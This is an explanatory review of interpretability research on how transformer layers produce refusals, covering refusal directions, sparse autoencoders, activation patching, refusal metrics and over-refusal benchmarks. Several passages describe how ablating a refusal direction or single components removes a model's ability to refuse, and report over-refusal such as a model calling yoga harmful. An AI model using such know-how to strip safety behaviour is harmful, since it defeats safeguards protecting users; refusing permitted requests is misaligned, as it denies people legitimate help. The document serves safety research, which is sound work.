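# How safety components in transformer layers build on earlier layers and make safe outputs more likely

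## How transformer layers build on each other, and what a safety component is

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of usually a few dozen layers that each add to a shared set of vectors. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and the same layers produce both these refusals and every other answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to determine what computation a trained network performs, have looked for the parts of the stack that refusal depends on.

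A component is any part of a layer's computation that a researcher can single out and measure. A safety component is one that makes a safe output more likely, and in most of this research the safe output is a refusal. Every component takes its input from what earlier layers computed, so a full explanation of a component in layer 20 must include what made it active in the layers before it. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, because outsiders can download them and study their internals. The exception is one production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

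### One request on its way through the layers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused because mixing the two chemicals produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either one alone. Whatever triggers the refusal therefore has to combine information from two places in the sentence.

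A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models, first splits the request into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The software also wraps the request in a chat template, a few marker tokens that separate the user's text from the answer. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the standard account of the residual stream, gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

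Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write them in a form that simplifies to this:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_new = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each layer computes new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output. The MLP output depends on the attention output, so even within one layer the two are computed in order.

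Positions exchange information only in attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted mixture of what the stream holds there, and adds the result at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weight matrices control where a head draws from and what it copies. In the cleaning example, a head can bring information about "bleach" forward to the position of "ammonia".

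The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at that position, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. Once attention has put information about both chemicals into one vector, neurons can respond to the combination.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. The model then chooses a token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one. Claude's refusals tend to open with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues used the token "I" as a stand-in for the initial decision to refuse and traced the computation backwards from it.

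This arrangement makes the last position of the prompt important, even though it usually holds a template marker with no content of its own. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the stream at this position in four open-weight models and found that it varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at the positions of ordinary words. Whatever the model has computed about the chemicals must pass through this low-dimensional position, and only attention heads can carry it there.

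### What follows from adding

The stream at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP so far. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a later component can read anything an earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them, and that information persists until something removes it. They describe the direct link between any two layers as a single matrix, the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. This matrix captures how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

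With this bookkeeping, we can describe a component's inheritance, the share of its value that comes from particular components in earlier layers. Attention weights and neurons are nonlinear, so dividing a value among its causes requires a rule, and different rules can give different answers.

Later layers can weaken what an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by writing the negative of what they read. Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it, so an early contribution becomes relatively smaller once later layers have written much larger ones. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar effect in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They strengthened a harm-related direction at layer 10 during a single pass and measured the log-probability of a refusal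 token at each later layer. It rose by 1.7 nats (a factor of about five) at layer 10, but the gain fell to 0.6 by layer 14, and at the output the token was less likely than without the intervention. Showing that an early component wrote something is therefore not enough to show that it mattered.

Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on attention-only toy models with at most two layers. The additive structure carries over exactly to large models, but the clean reverse engineering they achieved on the toy models doesn't.

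### Four kinds of component

Space in the stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers already contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons or dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore work with four kinds of component: heads and neurons, which are physical parts of the network, and directions and features, which are patterns that have to be extracted.

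A **direction** is a line in activation space, and the stream's value along it is a single number. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests and affects refusal when researchers change it. Researchers can use a direction to show that a property is readable at a given layer and, by intervening on it, that the property affects the model's behavior. They can't tell from the direction alone which part of the network wrote it, and it may combine several signals. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found several mutually perpendicular directions in Llama 3.1 8B that each predicted refusal, and they suspect that the usual single direction combines such signals.

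It is also easy to train a classifier that appears to read a concept from a model's activations. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, trained probes (simple linear classifiers on activations) to detect politically sensitive prompts. These probes could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. The two differed only when tested on a category left out of training, where the real probes kept 91–100% accuracy and the shuffled-label probes fell to chance.

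The attention pattern of an **attention head** shows which positions the head draws from, so heads are the natural place to study how a signal travels. The pattern does not show what the head copies. Later heads can also depend on a head that has little direct effect on the logits.

A **neuron** has an exact location in the model and a single activation value. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off disrupts all of its functions.

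A **feature** is an attempt to get around this. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active items from a large dictionary. Suppose a model's activations describe coloured shapes, and no single number in them stands for "red". The SAE's encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the few items that remain. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026):

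z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a function that keeps the entries sparse and non-negative. Ideally a picture of a red triangle activates one item for "red" and one for "triangle". Training rewards both accurate rebuilding and a short list of active items. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why it takes both: without the first, the encoder could invent labels that do not preserve the activation, and without the second it could use many small entries on every example. For a sense of scale, the SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rewrite 512 numbers as 8,192 possible features, of which 64 to 256 are active at a time.

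Dictionaries often fall short of this ideal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that when red things and triangles often occur together, a single "red triangle" feature represents them more sparsely than two separate features. A very large dictionary also tends to split broad concepts into narrow features. A dictionary could also combine a topic such as weapons with the form of a request for instructions in one feature, and an analyst would not know this from the feature's label.

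A worse problem is that the features depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations from different random starting points. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that seemed most important did not appear in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. They attribute this to a few extremely large activation values, which each run reconstructs from different features. These values also inflate the usual quality score. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed a third of the variance outside the one dominant direction.

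This problem may be less serious for refusal than it sounds, because researchers have mostly looked for refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the top features recurred 87% and 56% of the time, respectively, in Delisle and Tan's runs. Still, a claim based on one named feature from one dictionary deserves less trust than a claim about a group of features or about a direction that several methods recover.

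Claude 3.5 Haiku's features come from a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to replace the MLP neurons. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

### Removing a component, and swapping it

Finding out whether a component matters requires intervening on it, for example by ablation, which removes the component's contribution to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Ablating the head removes half of the neuron's input, so the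 completion fails. The head is necessary for the completion, but it would be wrong to conclude that it stores the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize".

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else. Zero is the easy choice, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros typically produce activations unlike any in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the component. An average value, or values from other prompts, is less likely to cause this problem.

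Activation patching goes further by taking the replacement activations from one carefully chosen prompt. For example, researchers run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the comparison excludes components that deal with language or sentence form. For refusal, Yeo and colleagues use pairs such as a request to build a bomb and the same request about a cake, and compare the probabilities of "I" and "Here" as the first word of the answer.

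Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient, depending on its direction. In the Nobel circuit, putting activations from a random prompt into the working run breaks the completion at the head, at the neuron and at either word, so all of them are necessary. Putting activations from the working run into a broken run restores the completion only at the neuron, so the neuron is sufficient. "This head causes refusal" could mean that the head is necessary or that it is sufficient, and a good explanation makes clear which is meant.

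Redundancy makes both tests harder to interpret. Some models have backup heads that take over when another head is removed, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. When this happens, ablation makes an important component look minor.

### Where the components come from

Nobody designs these components. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then fine-tune it, adjusting the same weights on a smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised safety fine-tuning the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and training raises the probability of the written answer, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

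−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training aims to make the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model.

Pan and colleagues ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using disguised harmful requests along with harmless ones. The model's score on a standard measure of harmful answers fell from 0.65 to 0.05. The developer's safety training had already taught the Instruct model to refuse, so the experiment isolates the effect of extra training against disguises.

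Both objectives depend only on the model's output text. Training changes whatever weights help meet them, and the resulting components need not match any human category. Pan and colleagues argue mathematically that directions added by successful training contribute to the training objective, but they concede that this doesn't guarantee a person could interpret those directions.

### A three-stage hypothesis

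*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma-2-2B, describes a rough three-stage hypothesis that much of the research starts from. In early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. Middle layers then write the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across positions. Later layers read that signal and, if it is strong, produce the words of a refusal. Only the middle stage is well studied, and the study describes the other two as poorly understood.

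*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along a harmfulness direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing how harmful the model judges the instruction to be. This suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found in three models that refusal depends on weights in a few consecutive layers, somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the stack. Frank found the order of the steps in Qwen3-8B, where a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, a gate head at layer 17 starts the refusal signal, and amplifier heads at layers 22 and 23 strengthen it.

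Other results don't fit this picture as well. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some layers to save computation. A probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts very well by layer 16 of 32. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though they still registered as dangerous at layer 20. Skipping or restoring a single later layer could reverse the outcome, but rarely did. Six refusals became harmful answers and one harmful answer became a refusal, while 170 refusals did not change. Recognizing a harmful prompt is therefore not enough to make the model refuse it, and later layers can affect whether it refuses as well as how it words the answer.

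It is also unclear when the decision is made. Li and Harris found that running the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 41.67% to 9.6%, while running them only as it wrote the answer cut the rate to 36.4%. This suggests that the decision is made before the first word of the answer. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, the one-time push at layer 10 died out, and Kompella and Mahajan restored refusal in 65% of cases by repeating the push at every step of generation. They also found that the change that produces the refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and is largest in the last layers, where attention worked against it. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they acknowledge that a model that doesn't may behave differently. The three stages may fit a single pass through an ordinary chat model reasonably well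 but fit a reasoning model poorly.

Testing the hypothesis on an actual refusal requires tracing each component's value back to the earlier components, and ultimately the words of the prompt, that produced it. It also requires identifying which components account for most of the effect. A dominant component is the direction that explains most of the change safety training made in a layer, while a selective component matters mainly for one kind of request, such as those about chemical hazards. Components must also be tested together, because individual tests can't show how they interact. Two heads that can substitute for each other will both look unnecessary when tested separately, and if a refusal depends on two heads working together, each will get credit for the whole refusal.

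## Measuring how likely a safe output is

To show that a component makes a safe output more likely, a researcher first has to choose how to measure that likelihood. Three common measures are the probability of the first word of a refusal, the position of the residual stream along a refusal direction, and a judge's verdict on the complete answer. A component may look important by one measure and irrelevant by another.

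### The first word

Chat models open most of their refusals in a few fixed ways. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list the opening tokens for each model they study. Gemma's list has only "I" (from "I cannot"), while Qwen's has "I" and "As" (from "As an AI"). They add up the probabilities of the listed tokens to get P, the estimated probability of a refusal, and convert it into log-odds:

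log-odds = log( P / (1 − P) ),  so  P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

When the log-odds of a refusal are zero, a refusal is as likely as not. If a component raises the log-odds from 2 to 3, the probability P of a refusal rises from 0.881 to 0.953, and its log-likelihood, log P, rises from −0.127 to −0.049. The predicted label is "refusal" both times, so a count of refusals would not show the effect.

Log-odds and probability can also rank components differently. Adding 2 to log-odds of 0 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.881, but adding 2 to log-odds of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found such a discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, where one token position looked much more important when measured by probability. It also warns that measuring probability can miss components that work against an answer. If the answer is already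 very unlikely, its probability has almost no room to fall.

Many studies compare a refusal token, such as "I", with one compliant token, such as "Here", instead of with the whole vocabulary. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits. Apart from the final rescaling, each logit is the sum of every component's contribution to the residual stream, so researchers can divide the difference among the components. Measuring this difference takes only one pass over the prompt.

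The opening "I" doesn't identify a refusal, because it could also begin "I'd be happy to help". In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined token by token, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that began the refusal itself ("cannot", "can't" or "don't") started at the seventh. Using a longer opening helps only partly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with labels for 11,000 complete answers. About 88% of the refusals began with "I can't", but the log-probability ranked a random refusal above a random compliant answer only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

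Yeo and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for refusal features with a fast approximation of activation patching that targets the first token. In Gemma-2-2B, the top features often related to things like creativity or programming syntax. They concluded that a single token can't accurately identify a refusal, so they limited the search to features close to the refusal direction and tested the results on answers of up to 256 tokens.

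One could instead score complete refusal phrases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several standard phrases, but notes that this favours short ones, because every further token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Its correction takes the best-scoring phrase y and divides by its length in tokens:

score(x) = max over y of [ log P(y | x) / |y| ]

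If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token phrase has a probability of 0.25 and a six-token phrase has 0.016, but both have an average log probability of −0.69 per token. Frank instead measures how likely the model is to answer a sensitive prompt. He has the model answer a harmless prompt, then computes the probability of the same answer after the matching sensitive prompt. This avoids guessing the wording of a refusal, but the answer may also become less likely because it doesn't fit the sensitive prompt's topic.

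### The refusal direction

The second measure uses a model's activations rather than words. Arditi and colleagues average the activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a candidate refusal direction r̂. The projection of an activation x onto this direction is the dot product r̂ · x.

Once the direction is known, this measure takes the least compute, since the model only has to run up to the chosen layer. It can also detect a refusal that opens with an unusual word. But someone has to choose the layer, the token position and the example prompts, and the measure leaves out the effects of later layers. It can also be circular, because any component that writes along r̂ raises the projection by definition, whether or not the answer changes.

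Frank checked a projection of this type against human labels, using 96 answers that Phi-4-mini gave under various interventions. The change in projection correlated with refusal at 0.43, but within each type of intervention the correlation was −0.09 (confidence interval −0.38 to 0.22). So the projection roughly tracked which interventions weakened refusal, but there's no evidence that it predicted which prompts the model would refuse. The second estimate is imprecise because almost all the answers had the same label under three of the five interventions.

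The format of the question can distort both measures. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it usually refused in open-ended form. The probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer, as expected when the prompt demands a letter. But the stream at layer 11 also pointed less towards refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction (the projection divided by the length of x) was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions and under 0.04 for the same questions as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. In Qwen3-8B the difference was much weaker and noisier.

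Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect to the instruction to answer with a letter, so comparisons of two prompts by either measure should keep the answer format the same.

### The complete answer

The most direct but slowest approach is to let the model write its answer and then classify it. Arditi and colleagues generate up to 512 tokens per answer, each of which needs another pass through the model, and then run a second model to classify the answer. A yes-or-no classification would also miss a change in log-odds from 2 to 3.

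Searching the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes less compute than using a judge model, and it works well for ordinary answers. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the results of this search differed from GPT-4's by 2.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.2% for Llama-3-70B.

Phrase matching works much less well once researchers change a model's internals. Yeo and colleagues found that it can detect refusals to some extent, but that the absence of a refusal phrase doesn't reliably indicate compliance. When they changed features in Llama-3.1-8B too strongly, the model answered one harmful request by repeating "the" and another with generic advice on starting a small business. Phrase matching counts both answers as compliance, so a component whose removal merely breaks the model would look like a safety component.

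Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for safe and unsafe text, also had trouble with incoherent answers. Yeo and colleagues report in their main text that it often gave them low risk scores, but contradict this in their appendix, where they report that it often flagged them as unsafe. Either error would distort an ablation study. They switched to the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer fulfills the harmful request.

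Researchers usually report a judge's reliability as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), four judges scored between 0.74 and 0.94 against human labels. Refusal may be easier to judge than compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main ones on 94–95% of answers when judging refusal but only 85–91% when judging compliance. However, the two ranges come from different sets of answers.

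Some errors are systematic. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, checked 500 verdicts by hand and found 43 safe answers that the judge had labeled unsafe. In all 43, the model clearly refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. Frank found a similar bias in answers produced under interventions, where automated labels undercounted refusals. Human labels raised the estimated refusal rate from 57.9% to 69.7% in Phi-4-mini and from 4.7% to 7.9% in Qwen3-8B.

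A judge that does well on ordinary answers may still fail on unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on adversarial prompts and unfamiliar models, and many performed close to random guessing. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each experimental condition without knowing the condition. It makes sense to use log-odds to search through many components and full answers to confirm the few that matter. Arditi and colleagues do this when they select a direction with the first-token measure and evaluate it on complete answers.

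### Matched prompts

All three measures require a comparison, so researchers use matched pairs of prompts, such as Yeo and colleagues' requests about a bomb and a cake. The prompts should differ in only one respect because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching finds the activations that process the difference between them. If only the cake request were a question or in French, patching would also pick up components that handle question form or language, and the researcher might mistake them for safety components.

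A prompt about a bomb and one about a cake differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a component that responds to baking could be mistaken for a safety component. Using several kinds of pairs reduces this risk. For instance, "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" share the alarming verb but differ in the target. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of political censorship, matches questions about Tiananmen with equally pointed ones about the Kent State shootings.

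Patching is also easiest when both prompts have the same number of tokens, which limits the choice of pairs. To avoid this, Yeo and colleagues used activations from the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed, instead of running a separate harmless prompt, in their main search. This isolates refusal, but the results then depend on how well that direction captures it.

Arditi and colleagues also discard harmful prompts with negative log-odds of refusal and harmless prompts with positive ones. This gives a cleaner contrast but leaves out the borderline requests where a small component might determine whether the model refuses.

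### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts but would be useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*. Their test has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?", and 200 unsafe prompts, most of them made by slightly editing the safe ones. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

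*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines both kinds of mistake on XSTest into one error rate:

error = (250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts answered

A model that refuses everything has an error of 56%, and one that answers everything has an error of 44%. Reporting the two shares separately is more informative because very different models can have the same total error.

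XSTest has become too easy for newer models. Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-3-70B handled nearly all of its safe prompts properly. Their test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 harder prompts and 600 toxic ones. To create the safe prompts, they had a model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

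Researchers also need to compare a component's effect on harmful and harmless prompts. If the component adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal on both, it makes the model more likely to refuse in general. To show that it helps the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, they have to find a larger effect on the harmful prompts.

### What counts as a refusal

Studies also use the word "refusal" for different outputs. In most of them, it means a written statement that declines the request. But developers also train models to classify text, and the safe output of these models for a harmful request is the label "unsafe". The relevant log-odds then compare "unsafe" with "safe", and a component that raises them may only help the model recognise harm, which is a different step from declining to help.

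It is easy to lose track of whether a model was trained to produce refusals or labels. Pan and colleagues say their supervised fine-tuning teaches Llama 3.1 8B to generate refusals, but for the method they cite the 2023 paper that introduced Llama Guard, which outputs a label. Before comparing their components with those from another study, readers should check which of the two the training examples contained.

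Written refusals vary as well. XSTest has a category for partial refusals, such as answers that decline and then help anyway. In their multiple-choice test, Epifantsev and colleagues count any first token other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. In models that reason before they answer, the first token begins the reasoning, and the refusal signal may appear only at the end of the reasoning. For AI agents, which can act through software tools, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) labels the text separately from the tool calls, and a turn with only a tool call contains no written refusal.

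A model can refuse less often without becoming more open. In his study of censorship, Frank found that the refusal rate for politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations of one model family, while the answers became more slanted towards the Chinese government's position.

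## Finding the dominant component in a layer

Researchers have two main ways to find the direction that matters most in a layer. They can compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a single refusal direction. Or they can compare its activations on the same prompts before and after safety training, which gives a ranked list of changes. The top change in that list is the layer's dominant component.

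### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They computed the difference in means described earlier at each layer and each template token after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidate directions. They tested every candidate on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept one per model. They looked for a direction that removed refusals when ablated, produced refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behavior as little as possible.

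Arditi et al. (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and said yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the ablation, which removes the direction from the activations, on Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. The direction is therefore sufficient for refusal and, to a large extent, necessary.

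Subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, so a difference in means doesn't show that there is only one refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts activate a "weapons" direction and an "illegal" direction equally strongly. The difference in means then points halfway between them, which isn't enough information to recover the two directions.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) proves that if m independent directions differ between the two sets of prompts, the difference in means recovers one dimension out of m. The paper's measure of the error is √(m − 1), so with five directions the error is 2, and collecting more prompts doesn't reduce it. The proof assumes that everything unrelated to safety has the same average in both sets. Real prompts rarely meet this condition, so the difference in means may also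 include differences in topic or style.

### Comparing a model with itself

Pan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the training prompts before safety training and record the output x of each layer at the position of the first generated token.
2. Run the model on the same prompts after safety training and record the new output x′.
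3. For each layer, find the matrix W and the vector b that minimise the average of ‖x′ − (Wx + b)‖².
4. Subtract the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The fitted shift is then (W − I)x + b, and if training had no effect on the layer, W − I and b would both be zero.
5. Apply a singular value decomposition to W − I and rank the resulting directions by size.

The decomposition in the last step writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

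W − I = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular to one another, as are u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are gains. For example, if an activation has length 3 along v₁ and σ₁ is 2, training adds a vector of length 6 along u₁. So v₁ is the direction in the old activation that produces the largest shift per unit length, and u₁ is the direction of that shift. Pan and colleagues use the v's as their components. In layer 14, v₁ is L14-C1, the dominant component, and v₂ is L14-C2. They call the space of these learned shifts the safety residual space.

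The decomposition leaves out b, so the method would find no component if training added the same vector to every activation. The fit may also have too little data. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so predicting each number of x′ takes 4,097 coefficients, but there are only 2,600 training prompts, with one recorded position each. Many different maps then fit the recordings perfectly, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

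### Effective rank

To measure how many directions the change needs, Pan and colleagues use the effective rank k, the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values reach a chosen share τ of the total:

k = min { r : (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }

For example, if the singular values are 5, 2, 1 and 1, their squares are 25, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 31. The first direction explains 25/31, or 81%, of the total, and the first two explain 29/31, or 94%. The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80%, 2 at 90% and 3 at 95%, so a reported rank is hard to interpret without its threshold.

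The effective rank also depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. Singular values of 0.05 and 0.01 give a rank of 1 at a 95% threshold, and so do values of 50 and 10. A low rank can mean that training made one large change or that it changed almost nothing.

### What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

Pan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts were plain requests, and others were disguised using known techniques, for example as fiction. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, so many sounded harmful. They then tested the trained model on 60 new harmful requests in every disguise and on 480 new harmless prompts. The harmfulness score fell sharply, and the model correctly refused or answered about 90% of the time.

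The experiment used both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which taught the model different outputs. According to the paper's appendix, the target outputs in the supervised version were the labels "safe" and "unsafe". In the DPO version, the preferred outputs for harmful prompts were full refusals written by a larger Llama model. The supervised results are therefore about recognizing harmful prompts at least as much as about declining them.

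In the first ten layers, the supervised version had an effective rank of 1 at every threshold. The rank then rose to a peak at around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. Pan and colleagues take the constant rank in the early layers to mean that training neither added nor strengthened any directions there. That may be right, but the rank alone can't show it, for the reason above.

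Under DPO, the rank kept rising through the last layers. Pan and colleagues suspect that the preference data led to more varied outputs. The difference in targets would also explain the rise, because choosing between two labels requires only one number by the last layer, while beginning a written refusal or a helpful answer requires more.

### The dominant component against a trained probe

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the dominant component predicts refusal. They used the component as the weights of a linear classifier that separates refusals from compliant answers, and compared it with a probe trained for the same task. Both were highly accurate in later layers, but the probe did better in early ones.

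The best single predictor among the 100 largest components in each layer came much closer to the probe's accuracy in the early layers, even though every component selected this way was nearly perpendicular to the probe. Luck doesn't seem to explain this result, although picking the best of many candidates can produce a good score by chance. A similar search among directions from the trained model's activations, instead of from the shift, failed to predict refusals.

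Two nearly perpendicular directions can predict the same thing. Suppose harmful prompts raise two numbers in the activation from 0 to 1, and harmless prompts leave both at 0. Either number alone separates the prompts perfectly, although the two axes are perpendicular. A probe would probably weight both equally, so its cosine similarity with each axis would be 0.71. If the signal were spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the probe's similarity with each would be only 0.1. This fits Pan and colleagues' explanation that the probe combines many safety-related directions.

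Near-zero similarity is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a similarity typically about 0.016 in size. The directions' accuracy is the evidence that several of them carry the signal, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

Prediction accuracy stopped improving after about layer 15, but the log-likelihood of the correct prediction kept rising. Later layers apparently strengthen an existing signal by moving refusals and compliant answers further apart along directions that already separate them. However, the log-likelihood measures the classifier's confidence, not the model's probability of refusing.

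Pan and colleagues also tested the causal role of the dominant component, L25-C1, by removing it while the model was answering. Without it, the model lost its ability to refuse. Removing a smaller component, L14-C6, affected refusals of only one kind of disguised request.

### Does every learned direction serve the training goal?

Only a few components can be tested this way, so Pan and colleagues offer a theorem about all of them. Let J(θ) be the average log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct training outputs. Suppose training ends at weights θ* whose score is within ε of the best possible:

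J(θ*) ≥ best possible J − ε

The theorem then implies that every direction v in the residual space helps with the training goal in at least one case. There must be two contexts where the second's activations equal the first's plus a positive multiple of v, and the correct output is more likely in the second.

Pan and colleagues argue by contradiction. If v were useless, deleting it from the model's activations wouldn't change any output, so the edited model would have the same score as the original. They conclude that a model this close to the optimum can't contain a useless direction, because someone could have removed it.

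If the original model is within ε of the best score and the edited model has the same score, then both are within ε of the best, so there is no contradiction. For example, a model might compute two numbers and use only the first to choose its output. Training could shift the second number by any amount without changing the score, so this shift would be in the residual space and would be useless.

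The argument needs a further assumption, for instance that training penalises large changes. Suppose training maximises J(θ) − λ‖change‖², where ‖change‖ is the size of the change and λ is a positive constant. Deleting a useless change would then raise the score, so the exact optimum couldn't contain one. A model whose score is within ε of the optimum could still contain small useless changes, with a total penalty of at most ε.

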